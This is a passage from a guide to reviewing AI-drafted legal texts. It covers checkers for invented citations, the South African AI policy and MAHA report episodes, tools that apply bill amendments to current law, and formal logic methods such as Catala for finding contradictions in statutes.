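Such gaps caused many of the false alarms. The test texts contained 132 sound citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. Claude Code did best because it searched for the decision itself when a search by reference number found nothing. About 10% of the citations in the original briefs had no match in CourtListener, so a program that treats "not found" as "false" would wrongly flag that share of sound citations. The problem is smaller in countries with a good public database. A Canadian tribunal said that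 checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", the free database that Canada's law societies fund.

Long documents are another weakness. More than a third of the missed errors that the researchers analysed went unchecked because GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 actions first, even though half of the texts had no more than two citations. The longest brief they collected had over 1,000 citations. It is probably better to give a checker a few citations at a time.

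Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were correct. It found more than ten mistakes that humans had made when writing the briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. A wrong citation therefore does not prove that AI wrote a text.

Checking whether a cited authority supports the text is the hardest step to automate. Demir took passages in which a US court cites a case, removed the court's one-line summary of that case, and asked models to pick the right summary from a list or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, the right summary was missing from the list. Six general-purpose models still picked a summary in 38% to 86% of these passages, depending on the model. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and they saw only the citing passage, not the cited decision. A stronger model that reads the decision should do better. Still, asking a model which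 of five cases best supports a sentence looks risky, because none of them may support it.

Demir also found that accepting the best general-purpose model's answer only when a second model agreed, and sending the rest to a person, halved the number of wrong citations. The second model was of a different kind, built to return probabilities instead of text. Unlike a majority vote, this method doesn't pick a winner when the models disagree.

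*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one copy of a model to draft a legal answer and a second copy to check it claim by claim. The second copy received the draft and the sources, but not the first copy's reasoning, which might have swayed it. Measured against the judgement of two people with legal training on 148 claims, its warnings had 80% precision and 88% recall. In one example, the draft said that a contract did not address intellectual property, but cited a clause about revenue sharing. Checking only that the clause existed would have missed this mismatch. The system already had the relevant passages, whereas a reviewer of a real bill may first have to find them.

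### A draft with 40 citations

Suppose that a department asks a model for a memorandum explaining a new regulation, and that the memorandum cites 40 court cases. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being false, as with GPT-5.1, the expected number of false ones is

40 × 0.0657 ≈ 2.6.

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0657)⁴⁰ ≈ 93%.

Even at 1.23%, the lowest rate in the study, the chance is 39%.

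The errors may well be correlated. A model that has invented a case may cite it several times, and it may invent more cases on some subjects than on others. If so, the average would still be 2.6 false citations per draft, but more drafts would have none and the others would have more.

The department now runs a checker. The 6.57% includes only non-existent citations and mismatched names. At the recall measured for those two types, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 would miss an average of 0.17 of the 2.6 errors if they were all non-existent citations, and 0.43 if they were all mismatched names. The chance that at least one gets through is between 16% and 35%. GPT-5 missed none of these errors in the test, so at its measured recall it would leave none. But the test contained only a few dozen errors of each type, and they may have been unusually easy.

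GPT-5 would also give the reviewer more false alarms than Claude Code. The published figures imply roughly 0.4 false alarms per sound citation for GPT-5 and 0.06 for Claude Code, or about 15 and 2 false alarms for this memorandum's 37 sound citations. Only about 15% of GPT-5's warnings would be correct, compared with 41% in the test, because errors are much rarer in this memorandum than in the full set of texts, where about a quarter of the citations contained one. These are rough estimates, and a memorandum with few quotations might trigger fewer warnings. For a document this short, a reviewer with access to Westlaw may as well look up all 40 cases by hand.

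None of this covers real authorities that don't support the text. If the 40 citations were to legal provisions and the model made mistakes as often as GPT-5.4 did on Colombian law, about four would be wrong.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a reviewer with several hundred citations checks a random sample of 30 and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the reviewer can therefore rule out error rates above roughly 10%, but not lower ones. A draft with GPT-5.1's 6.57% error rate would pass the check 13% of the time. If 27 of the 300 citations in a document were false, the reviewer would still have about a 5% chance of missing all of them.

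As a rule of thumb, an error-free sample of *n* citations rules out error rates above about 3/*n*. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 citations, which for most documents means checking all of them. Sampling isn't much safer for short documents. If one of 40 citations is false and the reviewer samples 30, there is a one-in-four chance of missing it.

These figures hold only if the reviewer picks citations at random, rather than checking the first 30 or those that look odd. Since a program can quickly look up every citation, sampling makes more sense for step 6, where reading takes time. The reviewer should still read every authority that an important provision depends on and sample the rest. Finding one invented case in the sample is a reason to check the whole document.

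### South Africa's draft AI policy

Checking a small random sample of the citations would probably have kept the South African government from publishing a draft national AI policy with invented references. Most of the references in question were to academic articles rather than legal authorities, but the same steps apply.

The cabinet approved the draft AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it in the official gazette on 10 April (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The Next Web reported that civil servants, outside experts and the minister had all been involved by then. About two weeks later, News24 checked the policy's 67 references and found that at least six were made up (*Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations*, 2026).

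The journalists looked up the references and made a few enquiries to editors. One article had supposedly appeared in the *AI Policy Journal*, but they found no evidence that such a journal exists. Another reference gave a volume and page numbers in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, but its managing editor said the journal had never published the article. A third gave an issue of the *Journal of African Law* that doesn't contain the article.

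Six of the 67 references, or 9%, were false. An official who looked up ten of the references at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six, and looking up 26 would have raised the chance to 95%. Apparently nobody made such a check. Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) takes its title from a later remark by the communications minister, Solly Malatsi. Malatsi told a parliamentary committee that the department learned of the problem only from the press, according to the news site iAfrica.

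The department first told News24 that the errors were "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. On 26 April Malatsi withdrew the draft, saying that the failure "is not a mere technical issue" and that the most plausible explanation was unverified AI-generated citations. The department suspended two officials and planned new internal controls on AI, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Looking up the 67 references might have taken a day. The public won't see a new draft before March 2027, as Whitehead reported in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026).

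News24 also found more than 100 invented references in a South African white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which the cabinet had approved too. iAfrica reported that they appeared only in the reference list and that the text didn't cite them. A reviewer following Step 1 would have caught this without looking anything up, because there were no sentences to pair with the references.

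### The MAHA report

Whether a false reference affects the substance of a text depends on the sentence that relies on it, and this can vary within a single document. The "Make America Healthy Again" report, a US government assessment of children's health from May 2025, had at least seven faulty citations, according to Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*. Four cited papers that don't exist and three misdescribed real ones, so a reviewer who only looked up titles would have missed the other three.

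The invented papers looked convincing because their citations had well-known journals, correct formatting and realistic DOIs, the permanent identifiers that link to a paper online. One paper supposedly reported rates of anxiety and depression among American teenagers. A search for its title found nothing, its DOI led to an error page, and the cited journal issue had a different article by different authors. Some of the report's web links also contained "oaicite", a fragment that users have noticed in ChatGPT's output. Searching a draft for such leftovers takes seconds, but a draft without them may still contain invented citations.

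The White House blamed "formatting issues" that it said did not negate the report's substance. That was roughly true of the figures for teenagers. The original gave 20–25% for anxiety and 15–20% for depression, and the corrected version cites a real source with figures of 21% and 17%. It was less true of a claim about asthma drugs. The original cited a nonexistent paper for its estimate that doctors overprescribe them in 25–40% of mild cases. Harold Farber, the lung specialist listed as the paper's first author, called the claim an overgeneralisation of his research. The corrected version says there is evidence of overprescription but gives no figure.

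## Applying a bill's amendments to the current law

Clause 1 of the Rented Scooter Bill would pass a citation check because section 40(2) of the Road Vehicles Act exists. But a legislator who reads only the bill sees an instruction to replace one word with four and can't tell what would become illegal. To find out, the reviewer has to make the edit in the current text of section 40(2) and read the result.

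For this reason, most bills that change existing law are hard to read alone. Shortly before it passed, France's finance bill for 2024 contained 1,399 separate edits to 606 articles of existing law, according to *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (Etcheverry, Real and Chavallard, 2025). *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) found that amending words in 40 Greek laws from 2019 to 2025 were concentrated in the first five articles, which tend to contain a law's scope and main rules.

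Consolidation is the legal term for merging amendments into an existing text. Even judges can make mistakes without an up-to-date text. In October 2019 a German court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at the football club SC Freiburg's new stadium. It relied on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier, as Prior, Hof and colleagues recount in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (2025). The new limits were five decibels higher.

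A 1929 US House rule requires committees to show how each bill they send to the floor would change current law. For a large bill, committee experts spent weeks applying thousands of amendments to hundreds of statutes, according to *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023). Mador-Haim and Hershowitz helped build the Comparative Print Suite, which applies the amendments automatically and marks the changes. The House released it to Members and staff in October 2022.

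### How the Comparative Print Suite works

The program first searches a bill for phrases that signal an amendment, such as "is amended". It then translates each amending instruction into two small formal languages that a computer can execute. CIMPL expressions identify the provision to change, and AMPL expressions describe the edit. Here is a real instruction, from a bill about property that the government has seized:

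| Words in the bill | Translation |
|---|---|
| "Section 983(f)(8) of title 18, United States Code, is amended" | `select law("united states code"): title("18"): section("983(f)(8)");` |
| "by striking 'or' at the end of subparagraph (C)" | `strike is_end_of([subparagraph("(C)")], search("or"));` |

The second line removes "or" only from the end of subparagraph (C). If the subparagraph ends with some other word, the edit fails.

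The languages can be small because drafters use a small vocabulary. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz collected 284,094 amending phrases from bills of 2005 to 2018, and 130 words covered 97.3% of them. They left out bills that never got beyond introduction, because later versions have more standard wording. The grammar may therefore work less well on a model-written bill that no drafting office has seen.

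Next, the program fetches the provision, as it stood on the bill's date, from a database. This is difficult because no single code contains all US federal law. Drafters amend the US Code, the Statutes at Large and separate compilations of individual Acts, according to the Clerk of the House's *Comparative Print Project* (2020). One provision can also have two numbers. For example, section 401 of the Social Security Act is section 601 of title 42 of the US Code, as the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features* explains.

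The program then makes the edit and saves the amended provision under the bill's name, without overwriting the current law. If it can't make the edit, it alerts the user. The cause may be a drafting error, an error in the database or a fault in the program. The program gives a different alert if current law already includes the change.

### Results for the 117th Congress

Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran the program on the bills of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to the start of 2023. The program found 194,151 amending instructions, translated 94.5% of them and completed 69.15%.

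| Outcome | Instructions | Share | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit completed | 134,254 | 69.15% | |
| Instruction not translated | 10,670 | 5.50% | Wording that the grammar does not cover |
| Cited provision not found | 23,976 | 12.35% | Mostly laws missing from the database |
| Edit failed | 21,905 | 11.28% | A drafting error, a conflict with another amendment or faulty data |

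The remaining 1.7% parsed correctly but belong to none of these groups.

Failed edits are the most useful to a reviewer. An edit usually fails because the program finds the right provision but not the words the bill would strike. The drafter may have mistyped those words, or another amendment may already have removed them. If the program can't find the provision at all, the database is usually incomplete, but a reviewer of an AI draft should still look the provision up by hand because the model may have invented the section number.

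Mador-Haim and Hershowitz don't report how many failures were drafting errors, so the precision of the alerts is unknown. If drafting errors caused half of the failed edits and none of the other failures, only about 19% of the alerts would point to a mistake in the bill. The completion rate counts every edit that ran, even if it produced the wrong text, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

The Clerk of the House's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), a progress report from July, mentions further refinements to the program's language processing since then but gives no new success rate. More than 400 House staff can now use the tool that applies a bill to current law, after taking an online course. The public can't use it, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026), so outside readers of a bill have to make the edits themselves or find another tool.

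### Running clause 1

The program might overlook clause 1 as the model wrote it, because the clause contains no phrase like "is amended". An overlooked instruction would produce no alert. Suppose a drafter rewords it in the House's usual style:

> Section 40(2) of the Road Vehicles Act is amended by striking "vehicle" and inserting "vehicle or rented scooter".

The translation would look roughly like this:

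```
select law("road vehicles act"): section("40(2)");
strike search("vehicle"); insert "vehicle or rented scooter";
```

The search finds "vehicle" twice. House drafters add "each place it appears" when they want to change every occurrence. Without that phrase there should be only one match, so the program would issue a warning or an error here. Pennsylvania's legislative drafting manual has a similar rule for amendments to bills. If a word appears two or three times in a line, the drafter must specify which occurrence to change (Pennsylvania Code, *Instructional language*).

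Clause 1 could produce three different laws. The table assumes that the Road Vehicles Act doesn't already treat scooters as vehicles.

| "Vehicle" replaced | Section 40(2) after the edit | Effect on rented scooters |
|---|---|---|
| First time only | No person may leave a vehicle or rented scooter on a footway unless the vehicle is disabled. | Nobody may leave one on a footway, even if it has broken down |
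| Both times | No person may leave a vehicle or rented scooter on a footway unless the vehicle or rented scooter is disabled. | Customers may leave one only if it has broken down |
| Second time only | No person may leave a vehicle on a footway unless the vehicle or rented scooter is disabled. | Customers may leave one anywhere on a footway |

Changing only the second occurrence would defeat the bill's purpose, so nobody is likely to argue for it. Whether to change only the first occurrence or every occurrence is a policy decision. If a scooter breaks down halfway through a journey, the customer would have to get it off the footway if only the first is changed, but could walk away if every one is. The drafter should ask the official which the government wants, and write "the first place it appears" or "each place it appears" accordingly.

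### Edits that work but change the wrong thing

Once the drafter adds "each place it appears", the edit runs without a warning, whether or not the minister meant to exempt broken scooters. The program also can't detect when the bill cites the wrong section. Suppose section 41(2) of the Road Vehicles Act reads "The owner of a vehicle must insure it", and the model wrote 41(2) instead of 40(2). The program would find "vehicle" once and make the edit. Scooter companies would then have to buy insurance, and their customers could still leave scooters on footways.

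Instructions to add a sentence at the end of a section are even less likely to fail, because the program doesn't have to find any existing words. It can add the sentence to any section in the database, including the wrong one. A reviewer can catch such mistakes by reading the full amended section and the sections around it, and comparing the result with what the official asked for.

A comparison with current law also leaves out everything in a bill that isn't an amendment. For the Rented Scooter Bill, it would show only the effect of clause 1. Clause 6 would let the minister amend any Act, but the comparison would show no change because the minister hasn't made an order yet. Provisions that stand alone matter as much as amendments, according to the Clerk of the House's *Comparative Print Project* (2021). The House has a separate tool, the Bill Viewer, to help staff read the whole bill.

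### Fixed grammars and language models

Some US state legislatures have less need for such software, because their bills show the proposed changes within the text of the existing law. Elsewhere, the best-documented systems are research projects rather than tools that a parliament uses. Prior and colleagues describe a Japanese system from 2008 that applied amendments with 99.47% accuracy using only 16 search patterns. A Greek system from 2016 reached 37.1%, or 59.4% after manual corrections. The Japanese researchers had well-structured files, while the Greek team had to extract text from inconsistent PDFs, and Greek legal wording varies more. Like the American tool, the French tool Legistix turns amending texts into small programs, but *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) reports only preliminary results.

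A language model can skip the formal translation and write out the amended text directly from the current text and the amending instruction. This handles unusual wording better than a fixed grammar does, but a model that misunderstands an instruction will usually still produce a complete and fluent section, whereas a parser with a fixed grammar is more likely to stop when it can't interpret the instruction.

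In December 2023, Etcheverry and colleagues tested how well the June 2023 version of GPT-4 could apply the French finance bill's amendments to the current law. It could process 91.3% of the cases and got 61.4% of those right. The researchers made the answer key by correcting GPT-4's own output, which may have raised its score. In earlier tests with small open models, one with 3 billion parameters tended to return the old text unchanged, while one with 7 billion sometimes added invented text. A reader could miss either mistake without the original text to compare.

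Prior and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply 908 amendments to four German codes. Its text matched the official version exactly in 50.33% of cases. Some errors came from badly extracted PDFs, so the model's own accuracy was probably somewhat higher. The Income Tax Act had the lowest rate of exact matches, 30.16%, but the highest score on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, about 99%. One wrong word in a long section barely affects such a score.

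A lawyer then reviewed 100 of the imperfect texts and found that 78% needed only trivial corrections. But a mistake that is easy to correct can still do a lot of harm if nobody notices it. For example, changing "may" to "must" can be corrected with one word, but the researchers' severity scale counts it as a major change.

The model did worse when it had to apply several amendments in a row. In one example, the first amendment adds a sentence to the Criminal Code about property damage above 10,000 euros, and the second changes the words "10,000 euros" in that new sentence. If the model gets the first edit wrong, the second may have nothing to change. Across 117 such chains, with an average of 2.79 amendments each, only 20.51% of the final texts were exact. That is close to what independent errors would produce:

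0.5033^2.79 ≈ 15%.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) still cited these figures for consolidation in November 2026, although much stronger models than GPT-4.1-mini had appeared by then. Current models would probably score far higher, but even a low error rate produces many mistakes in a large bill. A model that made 99% of the edits correctly would still get about 14 of the French finance bill's 1,399 wrong.

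The model also needs the current text of the law. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* describes another 2026 study in which outdated documents caused models to abandon answers they had previously got right. Anyone who pastes a section into a chatbot should first check the date of that version.

A drafting office could combine the two methods by having a language model translate each instruction into a language like AMPL and having a conventional program make the edit. The model could still misread an instruction, but it couldn't change words elsewhere in the section, and the program would visibly fail if it searched for words that aren't there.

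If a model has written out the amended text, the reviewer can run an ordinary comparison program on the old and new versions and match every difference to an instruction in the bill. This works well for small edits but poorly when text has moved. When a House committee combined a Colorado wilderness bill with five others, Microsoft Word marked the whole original as deleted and the combined text as new, although much of the wording was the same. In such cases, the reviewer has to match the old sections to the new ones and then compare each pair.

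## Checking definitions, cross-references and logical consistency

Once clause 1 fits the Road Vehicles Act, the reviewer can check whether the Rented Scooter Bill's clauses are consistent with each other. A text search exposes some faults. Others appear only when someone reads two clauses together and finds a case in which nobody could obey both.

### Mechanical checks

A program can list every term the bill defines and count how often each appears elsewhere. "Operator" passes because clauses 3 and 5 use it. A defined term that appears nowhere else is usually harmless, but it may be left over from a clause that someone deleted by mistake.

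Finding terms that lack a definition is harder, since most words in a bill don't need one. It helps to list who has each duty or power. In this bill the list is operator, provider, operator, minister, and "provider" stands out because clause 2 doesn't define it. The model may have used it as a synonym for "operator", which is risky in a statute because a court may infer that a different word has a different meaning.

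"Rented scooter" in clause 1 is also undefined, and defining it in clause 2 wouldn't help. The definitions in clause 2 apply "in this Act", but clause 1 inserts the phrase into the Road Vehicles Act, which needs its own definition.

A program can also confirm that each cross-reference leads to an existing provision, but not that it leads to the right one. Suppose the drafter adds "except to comply with clause 4" to clause 5, and the minister then removes clause 3. Clause 5 becomes clause 4, so the exception now refers to the clause that contains it.

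The bill has no start date, and "a year" in clause 3 could mean a calendar year or any twelve months. Adding a month to a date can also be ambiguous. If a firm has one month to pay from 31 January, the deadline could be 28 February or 1 March, depending on whether the nonexistent 31 February is rounded down or up. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) describes a tool that tries to prove that the choice of rounding can't change the result of a legal calculation. If the choice can change the result, someone has to pick a rounding rule.

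### Turning clauses into logic

Clauses 4 and 5 would each work alone, and a mechanical check finds only one problem in them, the word "provider". To test them together, a reviewer can formalise them by breaking each one into facts, conditions and exceptions. The facts are what someone must know about a case, such as where a scooter is and when the customer left it. The conditions determine when a rule applies, and an exception stops it from applying even when those conditions are met.

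| | Condition | Duty | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 4 | A scooter is near a school | The provider must move it within two hours | None |
| Clause 5 | The time is between 8 and 11 a.m. | The operator must not move it | None |

A logic program applies such rules to a given case and works out what follows. With a constraint solver, the user describes a kind of case, and the solver either finds an example that the rules allow or proves that there isn't one. A reviewer can therefore describe a case that ought to be impossible and check whether the rules allow it.

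Let *t* be the time when the customer leaves the scooter and *m* the time when the company moves it, in hours after midnight. Clause 4 requires *t* ≤ *m* ≤ *t* + 2, and clause 5 forbids 8 ≤ *m* < 11. No lawful *m* exists if

8 ≤ *t* and *t* + 2 < 11, which means 8 ≤ *t* < 9.

The solver might return 8:30 a.m. as an example, which is easy to check by hand. The company has to remove the scooter by 10:30 but can't touch it until 11. The solver wouldn't count a scooter left at 7:59 as a conflict, because the company could lawfully move it within the next minute and the solver has no information about how long it takes to send a van.

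All of this assumes that "provider" means "operator", or at least includes operators.

| Meaning of "provider" | Result for a scooter left near a school at 8:30 a.m. |
|---|---|
| An operator | The operator can't obey both clauses |
| Any firm that rents out scooters | Firms with 50 or more scooters can't obey both clauses, but smaller firms can |
| A contractor that collects scooters for the city | No conflict, because clause 5 doesn't bind the contractor |

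Whoever formalises the bill has to choose one of these meanings before running the solver. A programmer who types "operator" in both rules has made that choice, perhaps without noticing. The programmer also has to decide whether the two hours start when the customer leaves the scooter or when the company hears about it.

If the government wants operators to clear scooters away from schools, the drafter can write "operator" in clause 4 and add the exception to clause 5. Shortening the ban to two hours would also pass the solver's check, but a company whose scooter was left at 8:00 would have to move it at exactly 10:00.

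### "Whichever is applicable"

Section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, the US federal tax statute, contains an inconsistency of this kind. People who sell their home can keep up to $250,000 of the profit tax-free if they owned it and lived in it for two of the previous five years. A married couple can keep up to $500,000 on a joint tax return if, among other conditions, both lived there for two years. Otherwise the couple's limit is the sum of what each could claim alone. People who have to sell early, for example because of a new job, get a proportional share of the individual or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable". The statute doesn't specify which limit applies when only one spouse falls short of the two years.

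Suppose a husband has owned and lived in a house for years, and his wife has lived there for 12 of the required 24 months when her job moves. If each spouse has a separate limit, the couple can keep

$250,000 + (12/24 × $250,000) = $375,000.

If they get a share of the joint limit, they can keep only

12/24 × $500,000 = $250,000.

In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) tested GPT-4o in November 2025 on this problem, which the tax law professor Sarah Lawsky had already identified. When they asked the model to find any inconsistencies in section 121, it missed this one. When they added that two of the rules sometimes gave different outcomes, it picked the wrong pair. It found the problem only when they quoted "whichever is applicable" and asked whether the phrase was inconsistent. When they gave it a formalised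 version of the section, it again succeeded only with the third prompt, and its explanation left out one of the three relevant provisions.

These were single runs with a model that was already more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting result concerns the formalisation. GPT-4o had translated section 121 into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and the translation contained four mistakes:

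- It included only one of the two readings, so it couldn't have revealed the conflict.
- It reduced the limit according to how long the seller had lived in the home, whereas the statute uses the shortest of three periods.
- It reduced the limit even for people who had met the full two-year requirement.
- It let one spouse's history count for both.

The researchers found these mistakes by having GPT-5 compare the program with Lawsky's existing model of section 121. A reviewer of a new bill would have no comparable model.

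The corrected program showed when the two readings diverge. One test varied the time since one spouse had last used the tax exemption. The readings disagreed at every value from 1 to 23 months and agreed from 24 months on. At *n* months, they differ by $250,000 × (1 − *n*/24), which is almost $240,000 after one month.

The paper describes this as autonomous detection, which seems too generous, because people had to write both readings into the program before it could compare them. The result also depends on how the joint reading combines the spouses' different periods. In the example above, the shorter period gives $250,000 and the longer one gives $500,000, but the average gives $375,000, which removes the conflict. The statute doesn't settle this either. A tax regulation has since adopted separate limits, so the couple can keep $375,000.

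### Asking a model to look for contradictions

A reviewer can skip the formalisation and ask a language model whether a document contradicts itself. People often miss contradictions. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) generated 50 legal documents for an invented aerospace company and planted contradictions in them, such as two different deadlines for the same report. Human raters noticed a contradiction in only 43% of cases.

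The researchers then tested GPT-4o together with a smaller model trained to judge whether two sentences contradict each other. Within a single document, the combination's precision and recall were both 89.5%. Across two documents, precision fell to 66.1% and recall to 76.5%. GPT-4o alone had lower precision (74.4%) and recall (76.3%) within a single document. Across two documents, it found more of the contradictions than the combination did (88.2%), but fewer than a third of its warnings were correct.

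These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The test set contained only pairs of sentences that the researchers had planted or that one of their programs had flagged, so missing any other contradiction didn't lower the recall. GPT-4o received only the two sentences in each pair, without the rest of the document. If it had been given only clauses 4 and 5 of the scooter bill, it couldn't have looked for a definition of "provider" elsewhere in the bill.

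Real documents also contain fewer contradictions than test documents, which lowers precision. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), language models flagged 120 apparent contradictions in ten privacy policies, but only 18 (15%) were real. Each of the 18 was missed by at least one combination of model and prompt, which is a reason to run more than one. PolicyLint, an older tool built for privacy policies, flagged only five contradictions, and a program designed to filter out its false alarms rejected all five.

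A search within one document can't reveal conflicts with other statutes. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of altered contracts and other legal texts, treats these conflicts as a separate category.

### Catala and French housing benefits

Statutes often state a general rule and add the exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs away. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed the programming language Catala around this structure. It suits laws that set out a calculation, such as tax law, benefits law and some building rules. The programmer copies each paragraph of the law into the file and writes the corresponding code next to it, so that a lawyer can compare the two.

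*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) illustrates the logic with a simplified income tax. The general rate is 20%, but households earning no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. A family with four children and an income of $9,000 fits both exceptions. A program in an ordinary language might silently use whichever exception the programmer wrote first. A Catala program stops with an error unless the programmer has specified which exception takes priority.

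An error like this appears only if someone runs the program on a family it affects. CUTECat, a testing tool for Catala, searches for such families automatically. It runs the program on one family and records the conditions that determined the result, such as "income above $10,000". It then reverses one of these conditions and uses a solver to find a family that fits the new set of conditions. It repeats this to try to cover every path through the law.

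The largest published test of Catala so far covers French housing benefits, which go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, collected 106 pages of statutes and regulations and turned them into 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing the code together. Legal research and other programming took another 120 hours.

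The work exposed two errors in the published rules. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of figures that the calculation needed. The government corrected both in July 2022. A mechanical check of cross-references might have found the missing table, but it would have missed the other error because €459 is a valid amount. To catch that one, a reviewer would have needed the previous year's figure or a sense of what was plausible.

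Merigoux also found a conflict between two rules. The law has one rule for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to someone who shares a bedroom with a flatmate. Officials thought this case unlikely and never decided which rule should take precedence.

CUTECat later found the same conflict without any prior information about it. It generated 186,390 test households in under seven hours and found no other errors in the rules for rented housing. To check whether the tool was missing errors, Goutagny and colleagues planted faults in 20 copies of the code by deleting or duplicating exceptions and reversing conditions. It found all of them, in about half a second each on average, but these are the kinds of fault it was built to find. It could not have found the €459 error, because the calculation still runs without failing when an amount is wrong.

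### Does the code match the law?

The main objection to formalisation is that a proof applies to the formal translation of a law, not to the law itself. This objection matters more as AI improves, because proofs become easier to produce. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, work that used to take experts years. Those proofs started from computer code, which already has an exact meaning. A statute must first be translated into a form that has one, and *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of language models in legal reasoning, identifies this translation as the main bottleneck.

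Models make serious mistakes when they translate statutes. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, had several models turn French provisions into Catala code. The best one, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that they trained for the task, followed the language's grammar 93% of the time. But valid code can still misstate the law. In the examples the researchers examined, models invented start and end dates, and one left out an exception that began with "except in the case of". The researchers don't claim that the code is usable without corrections.

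Results for tax forms are much better. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) had models translate US tax forms and their instructions into code. GPT-6's first attempt calculated 95% of the test returns correctly, compared with 55% for Claude Fable 5.1. After GPT-6 corrected its code using a separate set of returns, it got all 51 test returns right. But forms are easier to translate than statutes, because tax officials have already interpreted the law and written it up as instructions for ordinary people.

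Human translators also make questionable choices. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* describes how developers simplified the law or made it less precise without anyone noticing. For example, an application form asks for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because using the date made the calculation easier.

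Catala's designers try to prevent this by having a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. The method is slow but thorough. Protzenko and Lawsky once spent hours debating a fine point in a text that Lawsky teaches every year, according to Communications of the ACM. Having a lawyer read finished code seems much less reliable. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students a Catala version of part of section 121 in which they had reversed a "less than or equal to" sign. Seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, and only two of them had spotted the error. The students had no programming experience and had spent less than two hours on the subject, so a trained lawyer would probably do better.

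A lawyer can use test cases to check the code without reading it, by working out the correct result for a particular household and comparing it with the program's. CUTECat makes this easier by choosing round sums of money where it can. But tests cover only the situations someone has thought to include or had time to work out. By the rule of thumb for samples with no errors, GPT-6's 51 correct returns rule out only error rates above about 6%, and only for taxpayers like those in the test. Han and colleagues note that passing a finite set of tests doesn't prove the code is right for every taxpayer.

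Another safeguard is to have a model translate a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the meaning changed during translation. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, April 2026) tested this method on 227 rules from two Texas statutes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. By a separate automatic measure, rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as rules that passed.

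Passing doesn't guarantee a correct translation, as Amrollahi and colleagues point out, because both versions can contain the same mistake. The method is particularly weak at finding ambiguity. If the model translates "provider" in clause 4 as "operator", the English version will read "An operator must remove a scooter", and the second translation will match the first. Having two people, or two different models, translate the original clause independently would be safer. If one writes "operator" and the other writes "any firm that rents out scooters", the solver will produce a case where the results differ, such as a firm with 49 scooters. The drafter can then ask the minister whether clause 4 should apply to that firm.

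## Checking a draft against higher law and other statutes

A bill can be internally consistent and still conflict with a law it doesn't mention. Clause 3 of the Rented Scooter Bill makes operators pay $40 a year for each scooter. To find out whether another law gives somebody else the right to charge them, the reviewer has to look outside the draft and answer four questions.

| Question | What the reviewer compares | Who gives the final answer |
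|---|---|---|
| Does the enabling power cover this regulation? | Each provision of the regulation with the section that authorises it | A court |
| Does the draft respect the constitution and rights law? | The draft with those texts and the court decisions that interpret them | In the United States, a court; in the United Kingdom, Parliament has the last word on its own Acts |
| Does a higher level of government already occupy the field? | A local or state draft with state or national law on the subject | A court |
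| Does another statute conflict? | The draft with every statute that could apply to the same conduct | A court, unless the legislature has specified which statute prevails |

Rights laws are short and general, so the reviewer spends more time on court decisions than on the text. Suppose the bill let inspectors enter an operator's warehouse without a warrant. A constitution may forbid only "unreasonable" searches, and the reviewer would have to read cases about business premises to judge whether this search qualifies. If the clause is unconstitutional, an American court can refuse to apply it. A British court can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights but can't strike it down, which leaves the remedy to Parliament.

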